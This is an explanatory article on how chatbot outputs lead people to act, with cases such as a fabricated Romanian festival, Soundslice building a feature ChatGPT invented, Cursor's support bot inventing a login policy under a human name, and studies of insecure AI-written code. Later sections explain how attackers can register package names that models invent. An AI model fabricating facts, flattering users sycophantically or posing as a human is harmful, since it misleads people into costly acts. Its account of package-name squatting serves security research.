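# How AI outputs cause real-world action through users' beliefs and decisions

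## How a model's statement becomes a person's act

A large language model is a program that produces text. Its makers train it on a very large body of writing to predict which words come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are language models that people can converse with. Anything the model gives a user is an output, such as a statement, a recommendation, a drafted letter or a piece of code. An output changes something outside the conversation only when someone acts on it, meaning that they do something they would not have done, or would have done differently, without it. People often have occasion to do this, since most messages to ChatGPT ask for information or practical guidance, as Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

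An AI output usually affects the world through a person who forms a belief, makes a decision, and then acts. This process can stop at any of these steps, and it usually stops before the person acts.

### The chain in one example

On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches and many private cars arrived in Jurilovca, a village near the Danube delta in Romania, for its Lipovan fish soup festival, which was not held that year. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) put the number of visitors in the hundreds. Some had bought tours from travel agencies. Others told the mayor, Eugen Ion, that they had asked ChatGPT whether the festival was on. Ion asked it the same question and got a yes, with dates, according to *Bedőltek a ChatGPT-nek* (Maszol, 2026), a report in Romania's Hungarian-language press. A false statement that a model presents as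 fact is a fabrication, which many people call a hallucination.

When one of the tourists asked, the output was yes. The tourist believed it, decided to go and drove there, which brought one more car to a village whose residents were not expecting any.

A correct answer would have stopped this at the start. When Ion asked ChatGPT how the mistake had happened, the reply was that travel platforms automatically create event pages to sell trips, and that these pages had counted as confirmation although the town hall had announced nothing. This is plausible, but a model's account of its own error is weak evidence of the cause. How often the answer is wrong depends on the model and the question. For *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) wrote questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform,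 because online text hardly mentions them. The model in their experiments got nearly all of the questions wrong. Three stronger models often got them right, though all three failed on the hardest.

The next step is for the user to believe the answer. Ion saw the same answer as the tourists but did not believe it, because he would have been the one organising the festival. People without that kind of knowledge have little to check a fluent reply against. Marcoccia and colleagues let participants decline to answer any question. Those with no AI to consult declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult one. In a replication where all the advice was deliberately wrong, the figures were 44% and 3%. Another of their experiments also asked participants how confident they were, and average confidence rose from about 30 to about 76 when mostly wrong advice was available.

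Experience with a bad adviser does not necessarily correct this. Jones and colleagues had participants discuss five reasoning questions in turn with an assistant that argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the always-right assistant far more than on the always-wrong one, 67% of the time against 21%. Without that feedback, the assistant's track record made no reliable difference, and the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time against 38% for the always-right one. The researchers had instructed the assistants to argue a position, which they would not do unprompted as ordinary chatbots, so the percentages will not apply directly to ordinary use. But people probably still need feedback to recognize a bad adviser, and the tourists got it when they reached Jurilovca.

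A tourist who believes that a festival is on still has to decide whether to go. The tourist might have thought the drive too long, or rung the town hall first. Ion complained that none of the travel agencies had rung. Checking can catch a false belief before it leads to a decision, but the people who most need to check may be the least inclined to. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with a chatbot, found that participants who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Having something to lose can make people slightly less reliant on AI. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid ten cents for a correct answer and took ten cents away for a wrong one, participants asked the AI for advice on an average of 4.93 of six questions instead of 5.44.

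A person can decide to do something and then not do it because a child falls ill or the coach is full. An act can also leave hardly any trace. Ten coaches in Jurilovca made the news, partly because so many people had made the same mistake, but a single car would not have.

### Three routes from output to act

A model's output can lead a person to act by producing a belief, which may be true or false. Even a true output can produce a false belief. NDTV's *ChatGPT's Wrong Advice Leaves Influencer Couple Stranded At Airport* describes two Spaniards who asked ChatGPT whether they needed a visa for Puerto Rico and were told no. That is correct for a short visit, but Spanish travellers to United States territory need an online travel authorisation, and airline staff refused to let the couple board without one. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025) reports that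 an Australian marketing strategist got the same answer about a trip to Chile, where it was wrong, and missed a conference. In both cases, the travellers did not apply for a document they needed. These omissions count as acts here because the travellers would otherwise have applied.

Other users already want to do something, and the output encourages them or tells them how to begin. Someone who has half decided to leave a partner may describe the partner fairly accurately to a chatbot and get back a verdict and a list of steps. This route depends heavily on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or reassure the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes partly from training on human ratings, because people often rate agreement highly.

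The remaining route is copying. A user can send, file or run a ready-to-use output as it stands, and may have no opinion of its contents beyond "this will do". This removes the step at which a reader would normally ask whether something is true.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits all three fairly well. A person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might lead them to believe that the land is degraded scrub when it is home to endangered species. Or they might know the facts, but the conversation leads them to put economic need first. Or they might know the facts and want the forest protected, but be short of time and ask the chatbot to draft a public comment, which then misstates their position. Sharma and colleagues built the example to describe harm, meaning false beliefs and choices that people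 would not recognise as their own, but good advice influences people in the same three ways.

They also used a language model to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from December 2025 for these patterns. In conversations that could have distorted a user's view of reality, the most common mechanism was sycophantic agreement with what the user already thought. Fabrication was less common. They also found users who repeatedly asked for the exact words of a romantic message, apparently sent them unchanged, and came back for the next one. Some later regretted it, with phrases like "it wasn't me". The transcripts show only what users typed, so whether they sent the messages is an inference.

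These routes can combine, and they can involve more than one person. Euronews (2026) reported on an Australian tour operator whose website carried an AI-generated article recommending hot springs at Weldborough in Tasmania, which has never had any. The operator published a ready-to-use output, and travellers who may never have opened a chatbot believed the article and went.

In all of these cases, a person could have acted differently. That may not be true of a software agent, a program in which a language model selects actions and carries them out through tools, for instance by sending the email or placing the order itself. If nobody decides on a particular step, there is no belief or decision at which a person could stop it, and the causal explanation is about software. Sharma and colleagues cover both kinds of case, with a footnote that extends a person's actions to those "taken on their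 behalf". The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. A user who clicks "approve" on forty steps without reading them has formally made forty decisions, which is still a form of copying but very close to letting the agent act alone.

### Measuring how far advice moves people

Psychologists were measuring the influence of advice long before chatbots. In the standard experiment a participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise. The measure is

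weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) / (advice − first judgement)

*Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* gives the example of a participant who guesses that the flight distance from Paris to Amsterdam is 400 km, receives advice that it is 500 km, and settles on 450 km. The weight of advice is (450 − 400) / (500 − 400) = 0.5. Staying at 400 km would give 0, and fully adopting the advice would give 1.

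*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved from their own estimate 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested poor advice, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. Moving about halfway is usually sensible, because the average of two independent estimates tends to be more accurate than either alone. People therefore generally give advice too little weight, but 48% is too much when a bad adviser sounds good.

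The formula can give values below 0 or above 1, and it becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first guess, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) notes when applying it to forecasts made with AI advice. If the advice in the Paris example had been 402 km and the participant had moved to 410 for some unrelated reason, the weight of advice would be 5. Researchers handle this in different ways. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* resets anything above 1 to 1. It also uses absolute differences, so a participant in the original Paris example who moved away from the advice, from 400 to 350, would also score 0.5.

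*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* also cites an older warning that the mean may hide a mixture of responses. Studies typically report a mean near 0.3, which could come from everyone moving about a third of the way toward the advice, or from seven people ignoring it and three adopting it completely. The difference hardly matters when people are estimating a distance. But if the advice is to stop taking a medicine, three people stopping is very different from ten people each becoming slightly more inclined to stop. The measure also covers only judgements, which can change without leading to action.

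### Why low rates still yield many acts

A rough count of the acts that follow from wrong answers needs three numbers:

acts = people asking × share of wrong answers × share who act

Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people ask a chatbot a question in a year, 2% get a wrong answer, and 5% of those act on it. Then 20,000 people get a wrong answer and 1,000 act on it, so each user's risk is one in a thousand. The number who act depends on the number of users as much as on the model's error rate, so a model with a tenth of the error rate and ten times the users would lead to the same number of people acting on wrong answers. And since users of one model tend to get the same errors, all 1,000 may act on the same wrong answer.

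The last share has to be the share of people given a wrong answer who act on it. This can differ from the share who act on answers in general, because people may catch absurd errors and act only on plausible ones.

Sharma and colleagues found that 0.076% of the conversations in their sample had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion or supplying fabricated information. At a hundred million conversations a day, which they consider a conservative figure for a large chatbot, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. These conversations could mislead users, but most may have led to nothing. Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of an action at odds with the user's own values in 0.018%. The researchers think these are probably lower bounds, because people who come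 to regret something seldom go back and tell the chatbot. The rates rest on a language model's ratings. More than 95% of those were within one step of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four steps.

### What would have happened anyway

Even a perfect count of people who got a wrong answer and then did what it suggested would overstate how many acted because of it, since some would have done the same thing without asking. In the invented example, if 3% would have done so anyway, only the other 2% acted because of the output, so it caused 400 of the thousand acts.

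The Jurilovca case shows how hard that 3% is to find. Travel agencies had been advertising trips to the festival since early summer, with conflicting dates. *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Mazilu, 2026) reports that the local authority had said beforehand that the event would not take place, but Maszol quotes the mayor as saying only that the authority had never announced one. Either way, many people came without consulting ChatGPT. Some who did ask it had probably seen a poster first, and might have come whatever the answer. If ChatGPT's explanation of its error is right, the agencies' pages misled both the model and the tourists. Comparing people who asked with people who didn't would not isolate ChatGPT's effect either, because someone who asks whether a festival is on is already thinking of going.

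The usual remedy is a randomised trial. Researchers assign participants by chance either to receive the thing being studied or to join a control group that doesn't. The groups then differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference too large to be chance is the effect of what was studied. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the United Kingdom. Of those who talked to a chatbot about their health, career or relationships, 75.6% reported two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. In the control group, who had only chatted about hobbies, 59.5% reported the same. The difference of about 16 percentage points is a better measure of the advice's influence than the 75.6% alone. It is still only an approximation of the effect of getting advice compared with getting none, because a chat about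 hobbies can also contain suggestions and both percentages rely on people's own reports.

A trial can also measure the effect of advice without including a group that gets none. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 400 South Korean employees divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, then showed each of them, at random, either a cautious or an aggressive AI-generated recommendation. Everyone could then revise their choices. Some would have changed their minds even without advice, but that should happen equally in both groups and cancel out. The final portfolios of the two groups differed by about 37% of the distance between the two recommendations, and the content of the advice caused that difference.

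This experiment and most of those by Marcoccia and colleagues were preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to search afterwards for a comparison that happened to come out well. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that money would do less to bring back "I don't know" answers when AI advice was available, and they reported that three experiments failed to show this.

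Nobody can run such a trial on the outcomes that cause most worry. Luettgau and colleagues had to screen the chatbot's messages and replace harmful ones before participants saw them. The evidence for serious harm is therefore mostly individual cases without a control group, and how much a case proves depends on whether the person could have got the idea elsewhere. This is easier to judge when the idea was fabricated. Nobody had any other reason to look for hot springs in Weldborough, so it is fairly safe to say that the article sent people there. The case of Jurilovca is less clear, because visitors had posters to go by and the festival had taken place in earlier years.

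## Soundslice: a feature ChatGPT invented and the company then built

Soundslice is a website where people learn and teach music from notation that they can hear played back. In 2025, some of its users acted on ChatGPT's false claim that the site had a particular feature. As with the hot springs at Weldborough, they could hardly have picked up the claim anywhere else. Unlike in the Weldborough case, the users left a record of what they did, and the company responded by building the feature.

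Soundslice has a scanner that turns a photograph or PDF of sheet music into playable, editable notation. Soundslice's founder, the programmer Adrian Holovaty, reads the scanner's error logs to see which images it handles badly. In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) describes how screenshots of ChatGPT conversations started appearing in those logs. They contained ASCII tablature, guitar music typed with ordinary keyboard characters. Each row of hyphens stands for a string, and the numbers along it are the frets to press. The scanner could not read this format. Soundslice had never supported it or advertised that it did, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Hallucinated a Feature, Forcing Human Developers to Add It*.

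Holovaty told 404 Media that Soundslice received about five to ten images a day for a month or two, or somewhere between 150 and 600 in all. PC Gamer's *'Gaslight-driven development'* repeats the daily figure. The cause puzzled him for weeks. 404 Media reports that many of the screenshots showed ChatGPT telling the user to send the tablature to Soundslice, but Holovaty understood what was happening only when he tried ChatGPT himself and it told him to create a Soundslice account and import the tablature there to hear it.

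The answer was wrong but plausible, because Soundslice already had a tablature editor and a scanner for uploaded images. A user who looked round the site before signing up would have found features that fitted what ChatGPT had said, and would have spotted the mistake only by noticing that the site handled some forms of tablature but not this one. Creating an account and trying it was probably the quickest check, and it was also what ChatGPT had told them to do.

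### Why Soundslice built the importer

BusinessGhana's *ChatGPT hallucinated about music app Soundslice* reprints a TechCrunch interview in which Holovaty said the uploads used little storage or bandwidth. He was more worried about the site's reputation, because new users arrived expecting a feature it did not have.

He saw three options. The company could ignore the problem and accept that people were getting frustrated with its product for reasons outside its control. It could put banners on the site telling ChatGPT users that the feature didn't exist, which he thought "disproportional and lame". Or it could spend a few hours building the feature. The company built it, although an ASCII tablature importer had been near the bottom of the list of software he expected to write that year.

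Holovaty's list did not include getting ChatGPT to stop. Willison (2025) remarked that building the feature was easier than convincing OpenAI to patch the model. A company can correct its own website in minutes, but it has no comparable way to correct false information about itself in the output of someone else's model.

The importer made ChatGPT's claim true only in a limited way. Users paste the text into a box, according to Soundslice's help page. The company also changed the wording in the scanner so that people who went there with a screenshot would learn about the new tool. ASCII tablature doesn't specify how long each note lasts, so the importer makes every note a quarter note. It also assumes standard tuning and four beats to the bar. A user who imports a song will usually hear the right pitches in the wrong rhythm until they fix it by hand.

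Holovaty was glad to add a tool that helped people but felt that "our hand was forced in a weird way", and he wondered whether companies should develop features in response to misinformation. He also described the decision as meeting market demand. The demand was real in that people had gone to some trouble to hear their tablature, but ChatGPT had helped create that demand by writing much of the tablature.

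Several programmers on the forum Hacker News thought this was no different from an overeager salesperson promising customers a feature and leaving the developers to deliver it. Holovaty liked the comparison. It fits the developers' position well, but a company can tell its own salesperson to stop. A salesperson also usually brings in a customer who has agreed to pay, while Soundslice got users who had opened an account and were already disappointed.

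### From a false statement to a true one

Two separate decisions made the statement true. Users decided to upload their tablature because they believed ChatGPT, but Soundslice's scanner kept failing. Holovaty, who never believed ChatGPT, then decided to build an importer because he saw the uploads. His decision still counts as acting on an output, because he would almost certainly not have built the importer that year without it, but the output influenced him through what other people did.

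In a bank run, the best-known case of a false statement coming true, a rumour that a bank is failing can become accurate simply because enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money. But screenshots alone, however many, would not have given Soundslice an importer. The company also needed someone who could write the software, knew why people wanted it, and thought ending the complaints was worth a few hours' work.

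Once the importer existed, ChatGPT's answer was correct, and people who followed it to the new tool no longer caused errors. The importer's origin is already hard for outsiders to see. Soundslice announced it in the August release notes without mentioning ChatGPT, and the review of the year by Soundslice (2025) lists it between an MP3 export feature and some new editor commands. A model trained on those pages could learn that the importer exists without learning how it came about.

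### How many people acted

The logs are good evidence that ChatGPT caused the uploads. The uploaded images came from ChatGPT conversations, and as far as Holovaty could tell, nobody else was telling people to take ASCII tablature to Soundslice. ChatGPT must also have given many people much the same wrong answer, because one user's misunderstanding would not have produced several uploads a day for weeks.

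The logs don't show what share of people acted on ChatGPT's answer. Suppose, for simplicity, that 300 people each uploaded one image. That would be half of the people who got the answer if ChatGPT had told 600 people to use Soundslice, but only 1% if it had told 30,000. Holovaty would have seen the same logs in both cases, because people who read the answer and did nothing never reached his site. Anyone who created an account, found no button for ASCII tablature and left would not have appeared among the scanner's errors either. There may also have been fewer people than images, since a disappointed user may well have tried twice.

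Holovaty found the error because so many people acted on it, and the error at Weldborough was found the same way. Kristy Probert, the publican there, had "a lot of people ringing and turning up" over a couple of months, and We Are Explorers reports that she looked into it because the calls and visits kept happening.

### Companies that did not make the statement true

Two years before the Soundslice case, ChatGPT invented a feature for OpenCage, a German company, which did not build it. OpenCage sells a geocoding service, which programmers use to convert between addresses and map coordinates. In January 2023 some new users began to answer "ChatGPT" when the sign-up form asked how they had heard of the company. Many of them made a handful of requests during the free trial and then stopped. When the company wrote to some of them to ask why, a few replied that it hadn't worked. ChatGPT was recommending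 OpenCage for finding the location of a mobile phone from its number, and was supplying Python code to do it. The code was ready to use, so users could run it without knowing anything about geocoding.

OpenCage could not do what Soundslice later did, because a phone number alone doesn't reveal where the phone is. Finding a phone requires software running on it that has the user's permission to read its location. The Decoder's *Company wins customers via ChatGPT* names co-founder Ed Freyfogle as the writer of OpenCage's account. He published a blog post explaining the mistake, partly to have something to send to the people who asked every day why the service didn't work.

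The false claim was older than ChatGPT. OpenCage (2022) had denied it that April, and Freyfogle blamed YouTube tutorials, which he thought ChatGPT had learned from. The case allows a rough comparison between people and a model spreading the same error. Freyfogle wrote that the videos had brought in a handful of frustrated users and that the problem with ChatGPT was "several orders of magnitude bigger". He gave no counts, and several orders of magnitude more than a handful would be thousands of people, which is a lot for what he elsewhere called a steady flow of sign-ups. He suggested that people have learned to be sceptical of advice from other humans but not yet of advice from AI. That may be part of the reason, but ChatGPT could also have reached more people who wanted to find a phone.

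A business may also refuse to make a false statement true because of the cost, even when it could. In August 2025 the AI answers in Google's search results were advertising specials that a family pizzeria called Stefanina's had never offered, such as a second pizza for $4 with the first at full price. Customers who had believed them shouted at the staff. PMQ, a trade magazine for pizzerias, reports that the restaurant asked people on Facebook not to use Google AI to look up its specials and said it would not honour them. One of the family told WSB-TV that a small business couldn't afford to. The pizzeria would have lost money on every order, whereas Soundslice spent hours building its importer once and could then offer it to any number of users at almost no further cost.

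### Cursor's invented login policy

A company's own chatbot can also invent things about it. In April 2025 some users of Cursor, a programming tool with an AI assistant, found that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them asked customer support and received an email from "Sam", a language model. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature, but no such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the news spread quickly among developers after a user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, and that some users were reportedly cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, then apologised on Reddit, blamed an AI support bot for the incorrect reply and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

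Users had better grounds for believing this fabrication than the one about Soundslice, because it came from the company's support address under a human name and explained a problem they were having. Most people who heard of the policy probably heard of it from the posts rather than from Sam, so a single email could have influenced many people who never wrote to support. The company could easily have made the statement true by adopting the policy, but it had good reason not to, since customers were threatening to leave over it.

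It is much less certain how many customers left and why. Goldman mentions reports of cancellations but gives no number. Some of those customers may have been angry about the logouts, which were real, or about a bot that passed for a person. Melanie Warrick, a customer Goldman interviewed, had stopped using Cursor the week before because of an unrelated error and the canned replies she got when she reported it. So even an exact count of cancellations would not measure the effect of the invented policy.

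### Software that changed to suit the models

Holovaty believed that Soundslice was the first company to develop a feature because ChatGPT was wrongly telling people it existed. Programmers soon called the practice "gaslight-driven development". Niki, in *Gaslight-driven development*, gives an example from Instant, whose software lets programmers store and change data. Instant had a single command, tx.update, for both adding a new entry and changing an old one. Language models that wrote code for it kept using tx.create, which didn't exist, so Instant added it.

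Programmers who ran this code were copying it and may not have believed anything about Instant. When it failed, they probably saw an error message rather than feeling let down by something they had expected to work.

Niki sees some sense in giving way. The models were trained on many similar interfaces and tend to suggest the most obvious name, which is often the one a human newcomer would try first. A newcomer who gets it wrong usually blames themselves, reads the documentation and fixes the code, so the company never finds out. A model's mistakes can therefore show a company where its product is confusing. Niki admits that this doesn't work for a new and unusual design, because the model will keep suggesting the familiar one. The argument also covers only features that are easy and harmless to add, as Soundslice's importer was. A common guess about a product is weak evidence that the guessed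 feature is worth a larger effort.

By January 2026 the programmer Steve Yegge had made this a deliberate method for Beads, a tool he designed for software agents. Willison (2026) quotes Yegge describing how he watched which commands the agents tried and added the ones that didn't exist, over and over for four months, until nearly every guess was correct. Beads ended up with more than a hundred subcommands. The case resembles Soundslice only in that a developer built what an AI had invented. No person acted on a false belief, since the agents both invented the commands and tried to run them.

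Holovaty, Instant and Yegge all owned the products they changed. But when a model invents the name of a package (ready-made software that programmers install by name), anyone can register that name and decide what people who trust the model will install.

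## Unsafe code and invented packages that users install and run

People can test a chatbot's code by running it, and if it crashes, they know at once that something is wrong. But a successful run shows only that the program does what the user tried, and the same program can also let a stranger read the data it uses. A successful install can be similarly misleading when a chatbot has invented the package name, because the install command fails only until somebody registers that name.

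### Code that works but is not secure

Suppose a school wants a web form that adds new pupils to a database. The program behind the form has to send the database a command, written as a line of text, that includes the pupil's name. The simplest way is to paste the name between two single quotation marks. This works for Maria and Ahmed, so anyone who tests the form with a few names like these will think it is finished. It fails for O'Brien because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. That failure does no damage in itself, but it means that anything a visitor types can become part of a command, including one to show or delete other people's records. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language the commands are written in. The fix is old and takes hardly any more work. The program sends the command and the name separately,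 so the database never treats the name as a command.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants, mostly students, almost exactly this task and four others, including encrypting a message and keeping a program from opening files outside one folder. They randomly assigned 33 participants to use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. Everyone could search the web. The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks. On the database task, 36% of the assisted group wrote a secure answer, compared with 50% of the control group. On the encryption task, about half of the assisted group's answers were insecure, compared with 14% of the control group's.

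These differences are uncertain. The control group had only 14 people, so each of them counts for seven percentage points. The paper also gives conflicting figures for the share of control participants whose answer to the database task allowed injection, 7% in the text and 21% in the table of answers. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience and security training, the effect of the assistant had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This means that if the assistant had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in eighteen.

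Perry and colleagues' findings about trust are at least as important here, because trust lets people use code without checking it. On every task, the assisted participants rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control participants rated theirs. Among the assisted participants, those with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than those with secure ones. One participant asked for code to sign a message and got code that wouldn't run because a line was missing. The participant worked out the missing line from the error messages, wrote some tests, and submitted the code after it passed them. The participant had checked the code fairly carefully, but the tests covered only whether it worked, and it was insecure.

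Security experience made participants less willing to copy the assistant's outputs. On the database task, those with experience copied about 7% of the outputs into their answers, compared with about 25% for those without.

Two other early studies found less to worry about. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) gave students two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C, a language in which small memory mistakes easily become security holes. Among the 58 who completed code, those with a Codex assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students wrote themselves and 36% were in suggestions they accepted. *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), a 25-person study of GitHub's assistant, found signs that it helped with security on harder problems and made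 no difference on easier ones.

Differences in the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues mostly set short exercises in which security was the main difficulty, whereas in the other two studies the risks were hidden in an ordinary program. Perry and colleagues found no clear difference in security on their only C task either.

### Newer assistants and more experienced programmers

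The Codex models in the early studies are long out of date. Two studies from 2026 used newer assistants and recruited working programmers, and neither found that the assistant made code significantly more or less secure.

For *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired programmers through a freelancing site to build part of a small website where users could log in and save links. Some worked without AI, some with the free version of Google's Gemini and some with the paid version. The researchers checked each program for five common kinds of security flaw, including SQL injection and badly stored passwords. Among the 159 people analysed, the three groups' scores did not differ significantly, but people with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference,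 so they could have missed a small one. They excluded 30 people who finished the task but broke the rules, including seven who used AI despite being in the group without it.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers write two programs each, one with Copilot and one without. One of the tasks was to open an encrypted connection to a server. A common mistake is to accept any certificate, the digital document a server uses to prove its identity. A program with this mistake connects to the right server normally, but it would also connect to an impostor. Copilot made the programs more likely to work but did not significantly improve their security. Although the researchers had told all the developers that security would be evaluated, only two of the 44 mentioned it in their requests to Copilot,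 and many believed that an insecure program was secure. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so current models may do better.

Still, what an assistant suggests can change what people do, as in the pension experiment with cautious and aggressive recommendations. Jost and colleagues describe an experiment by Oh and colleagues in which 30 professionals wrote code in a laboratory, some of them with an assistant that had been tampered with to suggest insecure code. The developers who used it were more likely to write insecure code.

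People also write insecure code without AI, so an ordinary assistant may make little difference on average, and some of the flaws in its code would have occurred anyway. In the study by Perry and colleagues, only half of the control group wrote a secure answer to the database task. Programmers were also copying insecure code long before chatbots. Perry and colleagues cite a finding that 15.4% of Android apps contained snippets from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, and that nearly all of those snippets had vulnerabilities.

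This argument doesn't apply to people who can't program, and none of these studies included them. Without an assistant they would probably have no app, so any flaw in an app they publish results from acting on the output. Jost and colleagues' finding about experience suggests they would also be the least likely to notice the flaw.

### What users ask about their code

Participants in a study may behave differently from people who just want a program. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) used a scanner to check the code in 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations, from April 2023 to May 2024, for patterns that often make programs insecure. Nearly 15% of the C and C++ programs used at least one function that is prone to memory errors. Among conversations with code for hashing, a technique for scrambling data such as stored passwords, the scanner flagged about a fifth. Weak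 random numbers were a problem in fewer than 1% of the cases the researchers checked. Some of the scanner's warnings are false alarms because it can't determine whether a program will handle input from a stranger. It also misses flaws that don't match a known pattern.

The users seldom brought up security. The scanner flagged code in 1,214 of the English-language conversations, but an automatic classifier that sorted users' messages by purpose placed only six of their follow-ups under secure coding. In most follow-ups, users asked for bug fixes or more code. The classifier will have made mistakes, but its result is consistent with the finding that two of 44 developers mentioned security to Copilot. Some users may have checked the code elsewhere or never used it.

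Published code is better evidence that people acted. Fu and colleagues, as summarised by Mousavi and colleagues, examined snippets that developers had produced with Copilot and two similar tools and put into public GitHub projects. About 30% had security weaknesses. These developers had at least kept and published the code, although a weakness does harm only if someone exploits it.

People notice faults that stop a program working much sooner than security flaws, which a program's owner may not notice even after someone has broken in. Jost and colleagues mention an outage that led Amazon to bring in senior engineers to deal with problems from AI-assisted changes.

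### Package names that do not exist

Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They install packages from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, with a one-line command that contains the package's name. Models sometimes write these commands with invented package names. If nobody has registered the name, the user gets an error message. But anyone with an email address can register an unclaimed name, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads, as Churilov (2026) notes in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*. The same command then installs whatever that person has uploaded. Soundslice's owner wanted to help users by building what ChatGPT had invented, but a stranger who registers an invented package name may want to harm the people who install it.

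People try to use packages that don't exist. In the conversations that Khanmohammadi and colleagues collected, 285 of the 1,984 Python packages in ChatGPT's code did not exist, nor did 21 of the 606 JavaScript packages. The researchers read the English conversations in which these names came up and found that no user suspected the package might not exist, and ChatGPT never suggested it. Users typically kept asking about the error messages, which they had probably got by running the code, so this is fairly direct evidence that people act on invented names. The error was the only sign of a problem, and it disappears once someone registers a package under that name.

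The usual baseline for how often models invent packages comes from Spracklen and colleagues, who collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models, which anyone can download and run.

Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries in November. The share of invented names ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model of the five, had a rate of 4.8%, so the best open models seem to have caught up with the commercial ones, though smaller open models may not have.

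The best model of 2024 also scored 3.6%, so the lowest rate has not improved. The true comparison may even be worse for the newer models. Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it (opencv-python is called cv2, for example), and an automatic check can mistake the correct short name for an invention. Churilov removed such cases and made some smaller corrections, which together lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Spracklen and colleagues extracted names in much the same way without this correction, so their figures are probably somewhat too high. On the other hand, Churilov tested the models without letting them look names up, and a chatbot that can search the registry may make fewer of these mistakes.

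The five models had 104 invented names in common. Anyone who registers one of them could therefore reach users of models from four companies. Churilov suggests that the companies train their models on many of the same tutorials and forum posts, some of which call packages by informal names, and that the models apply the same naming conventions too broadly. Just over half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character. Outsiders can't register four of the 104, because they belong to a group of names that an existing project controls.

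### How often someone registers the name

Within roughly six months, someone had registered 25, or about 1%, of the 2,282 names the models invented. For most of the 25, Churilov looked only at the registry's records, so it is unclear what the packages do. One had contained malware, which npm removed, and two were empty. Security researchers also register such names to keep them away from attackers.

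Churilov had accidentally published the list of 104 shared names, and it was online for those six months. People registered one of the 104 names and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both cases. The leak therefore had no visible effect, but with so few registrations only a large effect would have shown up.

If 4% of package mentions use invented names and people register 1% of those names, about four in every 10,000 mentions lead to a package that someone registered after a model invented its name. This estimate is rough because it assumes that people are equally likely to register common and rare invented names. Many of the packages may be harmless.

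At least 23 of the package names that the models suggested in Churilov's test had previously hosted malware, which the registries had since removed. The attackers may not have been targeting people who trusted a chatbot. A name that a model is likely to produce may also be one that a person is likely to guess or type by mistake, and attackers were exploiting typing mistakes long before language models wrote code.

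### Two test packages

Researchers have tested whether people would install invented packages by registering the names themselves and counting the downloads. *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, a March 2024 post by Lanyado, describes one such test. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provides a tool called huggingface-cli in a package called huggingface_hub, but models generated instructions to install a package called huggingface-cli, which did not exist. Lanyado uploaded an empty package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, which Lanyado described as authentic. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports more than 15,000 downloads from December 2023 to March 2024 and cautions that their cause is unclear.

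Even an accurate download count wouldn't show how many people installed the package. A registry records a download whenever a machine fetches the file, including mirrors that keep copies of the registry and security scanners that inspect new packages. A company's testing system may also reinstall every package each time a programmer changes something, so one copied line could produce hundreds of downloads. Lanyado sensibly uploaded another package with a meaningless name to estimate how many downloads came from scanners, but this control doesn't correct for repeated installations by the same user.

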